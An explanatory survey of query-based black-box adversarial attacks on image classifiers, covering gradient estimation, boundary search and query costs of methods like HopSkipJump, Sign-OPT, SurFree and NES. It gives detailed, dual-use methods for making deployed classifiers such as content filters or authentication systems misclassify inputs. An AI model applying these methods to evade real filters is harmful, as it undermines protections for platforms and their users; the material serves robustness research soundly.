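# Query-based black-box adversarial attacks: gradient estimation, line search and the phases of an attack

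## What does a query-based black-box attack do, and what does it see?

A query-based black-box attack makes a machine-learning model misclassify an input without access to the model's internals. The attacker starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, sends altered versions of it, and uses the model's answers to choose the next alteration. A query is one input sent to the model, together with the answer it returns. Image classifiers are the main case because nearly all published measurements concern them.

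An image classifier takes an image, which is a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. The numbers are the red, green and blue intensities of the pixels, scaled here to between 0 and 1. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one but receives a wrong label. In an example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), a network recognises a tiger cat in a picture but labels it a bus after a small, specific change to the pixel values.

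The attacker starts from a correctly classified image, called the source image or x₀, and tries to stay close to it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered image gets any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. On small photographs, the untargeted attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reached a given distance from the source within 1,000 queries for most images, while the targeted version took 2,000 to 5,000.

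### How large is a change?

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image x' and the source image. The two most common measures of its size, which make "slightly" precise, are the l2 norm and the l∞ norm (read "l-infinity"). The l2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For an image of just three numbers, changed by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the l∞ norm is 0.04.

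The l2 and l∞ norms hardly differ with three numbers, but they can differ much more with thousands. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 gives an l∞ norm of 0.01 and an l2 norm of 0.01 × √3,072, about 0.55. Changing a single number by 0.55 gives the same l2 norm, but the l∞ norm is also 0.55 and the picture has an obvious speck. An l∞ limit therefore allows a faint change everywhere, whereas an l2 limit also allows a strong change in a few places.

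The same arithmetic converts published distances into changes per number. Chen and colleagues report a median l2 distance of 0.559 on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries. Dividing by √3,072 gives about 0.01 per number, or fewer than 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for colour. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice.

### What comes back from a query

Write F(x', c) for the score of class c on the image x', and c₀ for the correct class of the source image. The margin function compares the strongest wrong class with the right one:

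S(x') = max F(x', c) − F(x', c₀), with the maximum taken over all classes c other than c₀.

S is negative while the correct class has the highest score and positive once another class scores higher. In a targeted attack, the target class replaces the strongest wrong class, and S compares its score with the highest score among all other classes. φ(x') denotes the sign of S(x'), and is 1 if S(x') is positive, meaning that the attack has succeeded at x', and −1 otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, which for an untargeted attack on the source image is where S(x') = 0.

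Suppose a classifier gives a source image the scores cat 0.70, dog 0.20 and bus 0.10, so S = −0.50. One altered image scores 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so S = −0.30. Another scores 0.45, 0.48 and 0.07, so S = 0.03 and the label changes to "dog". An attacker who receives the scores can tell that the first alteration brought the image closer to being misclassified. An attacker who receives only labels can't tell, because the source image and the first altered image are both labelled "cat".

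Score-based and decision-based attacks differ in what the attacker sees. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's numerical outputs and so can compute S or something like it. In a decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label and so knows φ but not S. Decision-based attacks matter because many services withhold the scores. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) names cloud vision services and biometric recognisers as systems that often reveal only the final label.

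Some classifiers return more than the top label but less than the full set of class probabilities. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's Cloud Vision service as returning scores for only some of the top classes, scores that did not add up to 1. The paper also measures how many more queries an attack needs when it gets less information. It reports targeted attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, in which no number in the image could change by more than 0.05. The median number of queries was 11,550 when the classifier returned all the class probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label.

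The last of those figures reflects the methods of 2018 as much as the difficulty of the problem, and later decision-based attacks need far fewer queries. But a gap remains, and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, still describe score-based attacks as typically more query-efficient and more successful. Feedback can also come in words. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found that a multimodal language model's ratings of its own confidence are too coarse to guide an attack, but its stated comparisons of two images can replace scores.

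### Two optimisation problems

What the attacker sees largely settles which problem the attacker tries to solve. The first problem fixes the size of the perturbation and works on the scores:

minimise −S(x') subject to ‖x' − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖·‖ is whichever norm the attacker has chosen and ε is the perturbation budget. The quantity −S is the right class's lead over its nearest rival, and papers on score-based attacks call it the margin loss. The attacker can stop as soon as it falls below zero. The second problem fixes the outcome and works on the size:

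minimise ‖x' − x₀‖ subject to φ(x') = 1.

In the second form, the attacker looks for the closest misclassified point. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 29 query-based attacks, uses the first form for score-based attacks and the second for decision-based ones. A decision-based attacker sees only the model's label, so it cannot evaluate the objective of the first problem. The objective of the second is the distance between two images the attacker already has, so computing it takes no queries, and the label is enough to check the constraint. However, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) notes that attacks that look for the smallest perturbation need significantly more queries than attacks that only have to stay within a given perturbation size.

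Because of the second problem, a decision-based attacker must first find a point where φ = 1, however far away, and then work back towards the source image. Near the source image, the label is correct and φ = −1 at every point, so small changes don't show the attacker which direction to move.

Finding a starting image that is already adversarial is easy in most cases. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel at random and discard the result if the model gives it the original label. Chen and colleagues instead blend random noise into the source image and raise the noise's weight until the label changes. For a targeted attack, any image that the model already assigns to the target class will do, but Chen and colleagues warn that a search from an arbitrary one may get stuck at a point that is closer to the source image than its neighbours are but much farther away than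 the closest adversarial image overall.

Score-based attacks usually start at or near the source image, because the attacker can already tell from the scores there which changes help. This can fail when the scores are incomplete. In a targeted attack where the service returns scores for only the top few classes, the target class is normally not among them at the source image, so Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of the target class instead.

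Once the attacker has a misclassified point, they can also treat the second problem as a search over directions. Let θ be a search direction, a vector pointing away from the source image x₀, and let the boundary distance g(θ) be the distance from x₀ along θ to the first misclassified point. If there is no such point, g(θ) is infinite. The closest misclassified point lies along the direction with the smallest g(θ), so the attacker can minimise g. Xu and colleagues and several earlier attacks take this approach. But no single query returns g(θ), so the attacker has to locate the boundary by querying several points along the line.

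A second limit, the query budget, applies to both problems and caps the number of queries the attacker may make. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) includes it in the definition of the task, so an attack fails unless it finds a misclassified point within the perturbation budget before the queries run out. The query budget reflects the money and time that queries take. Ilyas and colleagues calculated in 2018 that a million queries to one commercial image filter would cost about 2,400 dollars. Chen and colleagues allowed 25,000 queries per image, which would take about 14 minutes at the limit of 1,800 requests a minute that they quote for Google's service.

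### The missing gradient

With access to the model's internals, the first problem is fairly easy, because the attacker can compute a gradient. The gradient of S at an image, written ∇S, is a list of d numbers, one for each number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which S changes when the corresponding number increases. For a small perturbation δ,

S(x₀ + δ) ≈ S(x₀) + ∇S(x₀) · δ,

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Under an l∞ limit of ε the best δ follows at once: move every number by ε, upwards where its gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative.

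Suppose that every entry of the gradient on a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01 and that ε is 0.03. Each number then contributes 0.0003 to S, and all 3,072 together contribute about 0.92, which would raise S for the cat picture from −0.50 to about 0.42. A real classifier is not linear, so attackers take several shorter steps and recompute the gradient at each.

If the attacker picks the 3,072 signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical change in S is 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017, and S is as likely to fall as to rise. Knowing the gradient makes the change larger by a factor of √d, which is 55 here. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 numbers, so the factor is 388. Dimension is the central difficulty for the black-box attacker. A larger image offers more small changes to add up, but random signs achieve a smaller fraction of the change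 possible with the gradient.

Someone who has the model can compute the whole gradient by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train neural networks, which works backwards from the output through every layer. This requires the network's structure and weights, and *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that most deployed systems release neither. An attacker who sees only scores could instead measure the gradient by nudging each input number in turn up and then down and comparing S. This takes two queries per number, so *ZOO*'s example of a network with 268,203 inputs needs 536,406 queries for one gradient, and an attack may take hundreds of steps. A decision-based attacker cannot use this method, because φ does not change under a small nudge unless the image is already next to the decision boundary.

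So some attackers estimate only a rough gradient direction, using far fewer than d queries. Others try random changes and keep the ones that help, without estimating the gradient at all.

The attacker can also get directions from a surrogate model, which is a model they own that was trained for the same task, sometimes on labels collected by querying the target. They can run backpropagation on the surrogate and treat the result as a guess about the target's gradient. Adversarial examples often carry over between models, but Ilyas and colleagues cite evidence that they do not always, especially in targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues use the surrogate's gradient as only one of several candidate directions, which they test by querying the target.

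### Who uses these attacks?

Many users of black-box attacks are researchers with full access to the model they are attacking. They use these methods because some defences make the gradient vanish or point in useless directions without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. A gradient-based attack then fails, and the model looks robust when it is not. Brendel and colleagues argue that this has led to premature claims of robustness, and their decision-based attack broke one such defence, defensive distillation. Black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from scores have the same problem, because an estimate of a masked gradient is also useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore built an attack that makes random changes to square patches of the image instead of estimating the gradient. On some standard benchmarks, it found more adversarial examples than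 attacks with full access to the gradient.

The other user is an adversary facing a deployed classifier. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give a social-media content filter and a phone's authentication mechanism as examples. They also argue that a plain query count misstates the burden on such an adversary, because a flagged upload can get the account suspended, while one that passes has almost no consequences. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, estimate that an account lasts for about 20 posts if the platform suspends it after ten violations and flags about half the queries of an ordinary decision-based attack.

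Researchers have shown that attacks on commercial systems are possible. Brendel and colleagues attacked Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers, and Ilyas and colleagues made a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. There is much less evidence that criminals use query-based attacks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The investigators picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. The study covers only one detector and a small sample, but it suggests that an adversary with a cruder trick that works has little reason to make thousands of queries to find a better one.

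## What steps do these attacks repeat?

The simplest decision-based attack picks a random direction from the source image and queries points farther and farther along it until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues note that the resulting perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. More elaborate attacks mainly add a way to improve the direction, which they do by repeating a short cycle of steps.

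Debenedetti and colleagues divide each attack iteration into three phases. They credit the shared structure to *AutoDA*, a 2022 paper on automating decision-based attacks.

1. Project to the boundary. Starting from the source image x₀ and a search direction θ, the attacker finds the point x_b where the line from x₀ along θ meets the decision boundary. The distance from x₀ to x_b is the boundary distance g(θ).
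2. Update the direction. The attacker looks for a vector u such that turning θ towards u shortens the boundary distance.
3. Choose the step size. The attacker picks a number α, which sets how far to turn, and θ + αu becomes the new search direction.

Projection usually comes first because labels are informative only near the boundary.

The queries in all three phases come from two routines. A distance measurement, called getDist in the literature, returns the distance to the boundary along one direction. Most attackers run a binary search between the source image and a misclassified point on the same line, and stop when the interval is shorter than the tolerance η. If the interval starts with length 1, this takes about log₂(1/η) queries, or about 10 for a tolerance of 0.001. A single check, called checkAdv, uses one query to test whether the model misclassifies the point at a given direction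 and distance. It returns 1 if so and −1 otherwise.

An attacker measures distance through a series of single checks along one line, using the earlier results to place each one. Suppose the boundary is at distance 10 along the current direction. A single check at distance 10 along a slightly different direction shows whether the new direction is better. To find out how much better, the attacker needs a distance measurement, which takes roughly ten times as many queries.

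### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack that Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, is the simplest case of the loop. It is a random walk in which the attacker keeps one misclassified image, proposes a random image close to it, and moves to the new image only if the model misclassifies it too.

Each proposal combines a sideways step with an inward step. For the sideways step, the attacker draws Gaussian noise for every pixel value, scales it to a set fraction of the current image's distance from the source image, and adds it to the current image. The attacker then projects the result back onto the sphere around the source image that passes through the current image, so the distance to the source stays the same. For the inward step, the attacker moves the image a small fraction of that distance straight towards the source image.

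Suppose the current image is 10 away from the source image, the sideways step is 10 per cent of that distance, or 1, and the inward step is 1 per cent, or 0.1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost exactly at right angles to any given line, so adding noise of length 1 puts the image at a distance of about √(10² + 1²), or 10.05. Projecting onto the sphere of radius 10 around the source brings the distance back to 10, and the inward step reduces it to 9.9. The attacker keeps the result as the current image if the model misclassifies it, and otherwise discards it and draws new noise from the old position, so the distance never grows.

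The attacker moves the image sideways because an image right at the boundary can't move straight towards the source image without crossing it. A sideways step may take the image to a place where the boundary lies closer to the source image, which leaves room for a step inwards. The attacker doesn't know in advance which sideways steps will do this.

Brendel and colleagues adjust the sizes of both the sideways and inward steps as the attack runs, because fixed sizes would work badly. The attacker first queries the image after the sideways step alone. On a small enough scale the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer than half do, the attacker shortens the sideways step, and if about half or more do, the attacker lengthens it. Only after a successful sideways step does the attacker add the inward step and query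 again. The attacker adjusts the size of the inward step in the same way, based on how often these second queries succeed. Closer to the source image, the inward step usually has to shrink for the attack to make progress, and the attack has converged when the size of the inward step approaches zero.

The Boundary Attack converges slowly. On an ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per image, although they needed far fewer to reach a perturbation that people would not notice. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the high query count to rejected proposals. A rejection shows that one particular change leads back across the boundary, but the attack does not use that information to choose later directions.

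The three phases fit this attack only loosely, because the attacker never measures the distance to the boundary and the projection is only approximate. Debenedetti and colleagues assign the checks on random points around the current image to the projection phase, since these help the attacker judge how far the image can move towards the boundary. The random choice of direction is the update phase, which needs no queries. The final decision to accept or reject is the step-size phase.

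### Four attacks that measure the boundary

In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) replaced the random walk with a direct attempt to minimise g(θ). Their attack, known as OPT, uses all its queries to measure distances.

To project, the attacker measures the boundary distance along θ. The new direction differs slightly from the previous one, so the attacker starts at the old distance, moves out or in by 1 per cent at a time until the label changes, and runs a binary search between the last two distances. To update the direction, the attacker draws 20 random vectors, adds a small multiple of each to θ, and measures the boundary distance along each altered direction. An average of the random vectors, weighted by how much each one changed the distance, estimates the gradient of g. To choose the step size, the attacker tries several lengths and measures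 the boundary distance for each. If a measurement takes 10 queries, the 20 altered directions alone require 200 queries.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept the projection and step-size phases but reduced the number of queries the update needs per direction. The attacker measures g(θ) once, then makes one query at that distance in each altered direction. If the point is misclassified, the boundary is closer in that direction. Each query gives only the sign of the change in distance, but Sign-OPT can test 200 directions with the 200 queries that OPT uses on 20. The code that Debenedetti and colleagues used defaults to 200 random vectors per iteration. In the *Sign-OPT* experiments, the attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

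HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, also estimates a direction from single checks, but it moves a point instead of turning a direction. The attacker projects by running a binary search between the current misclassified image and the source image, which gives the boundary point x_b. The attacker then adds small random vectors to x_b, checks which side of the boundary each result falls on, and uses the answers to estimate a direction into the misclassified region. The attacker tries a step from x_b in that direction and halves its length until the model misclassifies the new image. In iteration t, the first step tried has a length equal to the current distance from the source image divided by √t.

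*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) again does without estimation. The attack is designed for the l∞ norm, under which the best small perturbation changes every number by the same amount, up or down, so it searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker starts with +1 everywhere, flips the signs in one block of the image, and uses one query to check the new direction at the best distance found so far. If the check fails, the attacker undoes the flip. If it succeeds, the attacker measures the new, shorter distance by binary search. The first block is the whole image. Once the attacker has tried every block of one size, the next round splits the image into twice as many blocks.

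The table gives Debenedetti and colleagues' count of the calls per iteration. n is the number of calls used to explore the boundary around the current point, and m is the average number of step sizes that OPT and Sign-OPT try.

| Attack | Project to the boundary | Update the direction | Choose the step size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | n single checks | no queries | 1 single check | n + 1 single checks |
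| OPT | 1 distance measurement | n distance measurements | m distance measurements | n + m + 1 distance measurements |
| Sign-OPT | 1 distance measurement | n single checks | m distance measurements | n single checks, m + 1 distance measurements |
| HopSkipJump | 1 distance measurement | n single checks | 1 distance measurement | n single checks, 2 distance measurements |
| RayS | 1 distance measurement | no queries | 1 single check | 1 single check, 1 distance measurement |

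In the RayS row, the distance measurement happens only when the single check succeeds. If one flip in five succeeds and a measurement takes 10 queries, an iteration takes 3 queries on average. In the HopSkipJump row, the step-size search counts as a distance measurement because halving a length until the label changes gives a rough distance to the boundary along the estimated direction. This search usually takes fewer queries than a binary search with a small tolerance.

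### One HopSkipJump iteration in numbers

This example follows the first iteration of HopSkipJump, with a binary search of 10 queries, 100 single checks and three trial step sizes. The binary search puts the attacker at a boundary point x_b, at a distance of 10 from the source image. The example assumes that the boundary is flat in this area and that its closest point is at a distance of 5 from the source image. The attacker doesn't know this, but the 100 checks around x_b give an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For simplicity, the example also assumes that this estimate is exact.

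The first trial length is 10/√1 = 10. Suppose the boundary curves farther out, so that steps of 10 and 5 along the estimated direction both land on images the model classifies correctly, and a step of 2.5 succeeds. The new image is about 11.5 from the source image, farther than before. But the straight line back to the source image now crosses the boundary closer in, so the binary search in the next iteration finds an image about 7.6 from the source.

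The iteration used 10 + 100 + 3 = 113 queries, 88 per cent of them in the update phase. The attacker's best image did not change during those 100 queries. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, plotted distance against the number of queries for several attacks of this type and found long plateaus where the attacker was estimating a gradient. They point out that plotting distance against iterations hides these plateaus.

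Later iterations take more queries, because Chen and colleagues increase the number of checks in proportion to the square root of the iteration number. With the other figures unchanged, the fourth iteration takes 213 queries and the first ten together take about 2,380. Chen and colleagues allowed 25,000 queries per image in their experiments, which is enough for about 50 iterations.

The assumed 10-query search is also shorter than the attack's default. For the l2 norm, Chen and colleagues set the tolerance to d^(−3/2), where d is the number of entries in the image. The search then takes 26 halvings for a 224 × 224 colour image, which would increase the first iteration from 113 queries to 129.

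The 100 checks don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them as one batch if the service accepts batches. Each binary search query and each trial step has to wait for the previous answer. With batching, the 113 queries take 14 rounds of waiting, and the update phase accounts for one of them. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason why their attack also runs faster than the Boundary Attack.

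### Other ways to divide the loop

Maho and colleagues divide the loop of a typical decision-based attack into finding a point on the boundary, estimating the gradient there, and updating the adversarial image. Their division is close to that of Debenedetti and colleagues, except that it includes the choice of step size in the update. The division suits their argument that gradient estimation isn't worth the queries it uses when queries are scarce.

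SurFree uses no queries to estimate the gradient. The attacker draws a random direction at right angles to the line from the source image to the current boundary point, and to as many as 100 recent directions. The attacker then moves along a circle in the plane of the line and the new direction. The circle's diameter runs from the source image to the boundary point. Moving to a point on the circle at 30 degrees to the original line multiplies the distance from the source image by cos 30°, a reduction of 13 per cent. With the default settings, the attacker tries 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, in that order, and stops at the first misclassified image. A binary search of at most 10 queries then refines the angle. Each direction therefore takes at most 16 queries, or 6 if all the angles fail.

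The two routines don't fully describe SurFree, because its binary search runs along an arc, whereas a distance measurement, as Debenedetti and colleagues define it, runs along a straight line from the source image. Salmani and colleagues give a more general description, in which the attacker chooses a path and then searches along it for a closer adversarial image. The path can be straight, as in HopSkipJump, or curved, as in SurFree. The attacker can choose it at random, as in SurFree and the Boundary Attack, or use queries to find a better one, as in HopSkipJump.

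This description covers more attacks but leaves out a search. Each iteration of HopSkipJump searches along two lines, once outwards from the boundary point to set the step size and once back towards the source image. The description has only one path per iteration, so the step-size queries have no obvious place in it. The omission matters little for HopSkipJump, where these were only 3 of the 113 queries in the example above, but it matters more for OPT, where every trial step takes a full distance measurement.

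Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, start the cycle at a different point. Their pipeline consists of gradient estimation, step execution and boundary identification, which moves the image back towards the source image until it is near the boundary. They intend it to cover both score-based and decision-based attacks, but they acknowledge that not every attack uses all three steps and that only some identify the boundary. An attack that picks its directions at random, for example, does not estimate gradients. They want to detect attacks, and the pipeline describes what a defender would see: a cluster of similar queries around one image, then a move to another image and a new cluster.

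All four divisions separate choosing a direction, which involves as many numbers as the image has, from searching for a single number along a line or arc. They differ on whether the step size is a separate phase and on where the cycle begins, but neither difference affects the number of queries an attack makes. The division by Debenedetti and colleagues is the most useful for counting because it lists the calls in each phase. However, it can use one name for quite different work. In HopSkipJump, the step-size phase is a search for a length, while in RayS it is a yes-or-no test of a direction the attacker has already fixed.

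### Score-based attacks and poor fits

A typical score-based attack has the update and step phases but no boundary projection. The attacker starts at the source image, queries slightly altered copies, estimates from their scores which direction raises the margin function S, and takes a step that way. The attacker repeats the estimate and step until the label changes. Scores respond to small changes even far from the decision boundary, so the attacker doesn't need to move to the boundary before each estimate.

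Papers on score-based attacks still use the word "projection", but with a different meaning. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed image. This takes no queries, whereas projecting to the decision boundary takes a search that queries the model.

As Maho and colleagues describe it, the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues queries noisy versions of an image and builds a substitute score from the returned labels. The attacker can then use this score to estimate a gradient as a score-based attacker would, so the kind of feedback does not completely determine the loop. Each value of the substitute score takes many queries, which helps to explain why this attack needed 2.7 million queries in 2018.

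Pure random search fits the three phases badly. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, tries random patches and keeps each one that improves the scores. It uses no boundary point and no search along a line. Calling the random patch an update phase without queries, and the comparison of scores a single check, explains very little. The method most resembles the Boundary Attack, which also proposes random changes and keeps those that help.

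Evolutionary algorithms, which some score-based attacks use, also fit the three-phase division poorly, because they keep a population of candidate images and so have no single current direction to update. Transfer attacks build the adversarial example on a surrogate model and don't use the target model until the example is finished, so they have no query loop to divide. The three-phase division therefore describes a large family of black-box attacks, those that improve one candidate image step by step near the boundary, but not all of them.

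### The same loop in watermark removal

Digital watermarking researchers worked out much of this loop about twenty years before the Boundary Attack. A digital watermark is an invisible mark hidden in an image with a secret key, and a detector tests whether an image contains it. Someone who can use the detector but doesn't have the key can query it with altered copies of a marked image and look for the smallest change that prevents detection. Maho and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as a decision-based attack on a two-class classifier. Watermarking researchers called it an oracle attack.

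Maho and colleagues trace this literature to two papers, *Public watermarks and resistance to tampering* by Cox and Linnartz (1997) and *Analysis of the sensitivity attack against electronic watermarks in images* by Linnartz and van Dijk (1998). They find all the main components of current decision-based attacks in the watermarking work: a binary search for a boundary point, an estimate of the gradient at that point, and a search restricted to fewer dimensions. They describe HopSkipJump as very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González published in 2006. Earl's 2007 watermark attack used random directions without a gradient estimate, as the Boundary Attack did ten years later.

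Maho and colleagues claim that the later attacks resemble the earlier ones, not that they descend from them. The resemblance does not show that the old methods would have worked unchanged on deep networks with a thousand classes. Others had noticed the connection before the Boundary Attack appeared. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) matches attacks on classifiers with attacks on watermark detectors, and argues that strategies from each field can be used in the other. It argues, for example, that the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack could also apply to non-linear classifiers.

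Watermarking research has since borrowed methods from classifier attacks too. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) tests watermark detectors that give only yes-or-no answers. Its black-box attack is CGBA, a decision-based classifier attack that searches along a circular arc, as SurFree does.

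## How is a gradient estimated from scores?

A score-based attacker estimates a gradient by querying slightly different images and comparing their scores. Let f(x) be a number that the attacker computes from the scores of an image x and wants to raise, such as the margin function S. The directional derivative of f at x along a vector u of length 1 is the rate at which f changes as the image moves from x in the direction u. It equals the dot product ∇f(x) · u. The attacker doesn't know the gradient, but two queries give an approximation of the dot product:

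∇f(x) · u ≈ (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ.

The right-hand side is a finite difference. The probe length μ is how far the attacker moves the image to measure the change.

A few such measurements are enough to estimate a small gradient. For example, if an "image" has only two numbers, a and b, and its score is f = a² + 3ab, then at a = 1 and b = 2 the score is 7 and the gradient is (8, 3). With a step of μ = 0.01, raising a to 1.01 gives f = 7.0801, a slope of 8.01. Raising only b, to 2.01, gives f = 7.03, a slope of 3. The estimate from three queries, including the one at the starting point, is therefore (8.01, 3), close to the true gradient.

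The attacker can also measure slopes along directions other than the axes. Suppose the slope is 8.01 along a and 7.22 along the diagonal (0.6, 0.8). Then 0.6 × 8.01 plus 0.8 times the gradient's other entry must equal 7.22, so the other entry is about 3. Each measurement gives one such equation. An image of d numbers has d unknown gradient entries, so the attacker needs d independent directions to find them all.

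### One number at a time

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is an attack that measures the slope for one input number at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use a symmetric difference, with one query on each side of the current image:

(f(x + μeᵢ) − f(x − μeᵢ)) / 2μ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. A one-sided difference can reuse f(x) for every entry, which reduces the cost of a full gradient from 2d queries to d + 1. That is still 268,204 queries for a network with 268,203 inputs.

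ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient in each iteration. The attacker picks 128 entries at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries and changes only those entries. The attacker also searches for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to the full 299 × 299, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. For f, the attacker uses logarithms of the probabilities, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability and the logarithm makes small changes in the other classes easier to detect.

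On 150 ImageNet images, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. The average l2 perturbation was about three times as large as that of a strong attack with full access to the gradient. A single targeted attack first made the network label a bagel as a grand piano after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. The same attack failed when the attacker searched at one resolution instead of starting with a coarse perturbation and refining it.

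### How long should the probe be?

A long probe measures the average slope over a stretch of a curved function instead of the slope at x. In the two-number example, the finite difference along a is 8 + μ, so a probe length of 0.5 gives 8.5 instead of 8. If the probe is very short, the change in f is too small to measure reliably. If the service rounds f to three decimal places, for example, the difference between two values can be wrong by 0.001, and dividing by μ magnifies that error. With μ = 0.001, the estimated slope could be off by 1. With μ = 0.03, rounding and curvature together cause an error of at most about 0.06. Noise that a defender adds to the scores has the same effect as rounding, so the attacker has to use longer probes.

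Measuring on both sides of x reduces the error from curvature. In the example, the symmetric difference is exactly 8 for any μ, because the curvature raises both values equally and cancels out. For smooth functions in general, the symmetric difference's error shrinks with μ² instead of μ.

Published attacks use very short probes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues set μ to 0.0001, and the random-direction attack by Ilyas and colleagues changes each input number by about 0.001. One step on the 0-to-255 colour scale is about 0.004 in these units, so rounding would erase most of these changes if the attacker had to upload ordinary image files. Settings that work when a researcher feeds numbers directly into a network may not work on a web service.

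### Random directions

An attacker can also change all the numbers at once, in a random direction. If the attacker in the example measures the slope of 7.22 along (0.6, 0.8) and multiplies the direction by it, the result is (4.33, 5.78), which is 33 degrees away from the true gradient but still points uphill. The opposite direction would have given a negative slope and almost the same product. Any single direction therefore gives a vector that points at least slightly towards the gradient, and an average over many directions approaches the gradient.

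Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, use this average with one-sided differences:

ĝ = (d / μQ) × the sum over j of (f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)) uⱼ.

The Q directions uⱼ are random vectors of length 1. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient. The estimate takes Q + 1 queries, and Zhao and colleagues found that Q = 20 was enough in their attack.

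The attack by Ilyas and colleagues uses natural evolution strategies, or NES, a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. It queries pairs of images on opposite sides of x:

ĝ = (1 / 2μQ) × the sum over j of (f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x − μuⱼ)) uⱼ.

Here every entry of uⱼ comes from a standard normal distribution, so the vectors have length about √d and the factor d is unnecessary. Q pairs take 2Q queries. With 50 queries, an attacker can test 25 directions in pairs or 49 with one-sided differences, so pairing cancels the curvature error but tests nearly half as many directions. Ilyas and colleagues use 50 queries per estimate. They then move every number in the image by a fixed amount, in the direction given by the sign of the corresponding entry in the estimate, and bring the image back within the perturbation budget if necessary.

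The estimate from 50 queries is very rough. The usual measure of its accuracy is its cosine similarity with the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For Q random directions and d inputs, with Q much smaller than d, the similarity is about √(Q/d). With 25 pairs of queries and 268,203 inputs, that is 0.01. A step along this estimate should raise f by about 1 per cent as much as a step along the exact gradient.

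Even so, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images. Its median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps. If the gradient hardly changed between steps, they would together achieve roughly as much as two exact steps of the same length, which makes the result less surprising. In practice the gradient does change, more abruptly in some networks than in others. *NATTACK* (2019) found that NES's performance varied between networks, probably because the estimate is unstable where the network's output isn't smooth.

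### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs for a one-step attack. They computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a chosen share of its components, and set the other signs at random. They then moved every pixel value by 0.05 in the resulting direction. When they kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the components, the network misclassified more than 60 per cent of the images.

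The 20 per cent figure excludes signs that are correct by chance. Half of the remaining signs match the gradient by chance, which brings the total to about 60 per cent. The correct and incorrect random signs mostly cancel, so the step has about 20 per cent of the effect of a perfect one. This is still about a hundred times the typical effect of a step with purely random signs.

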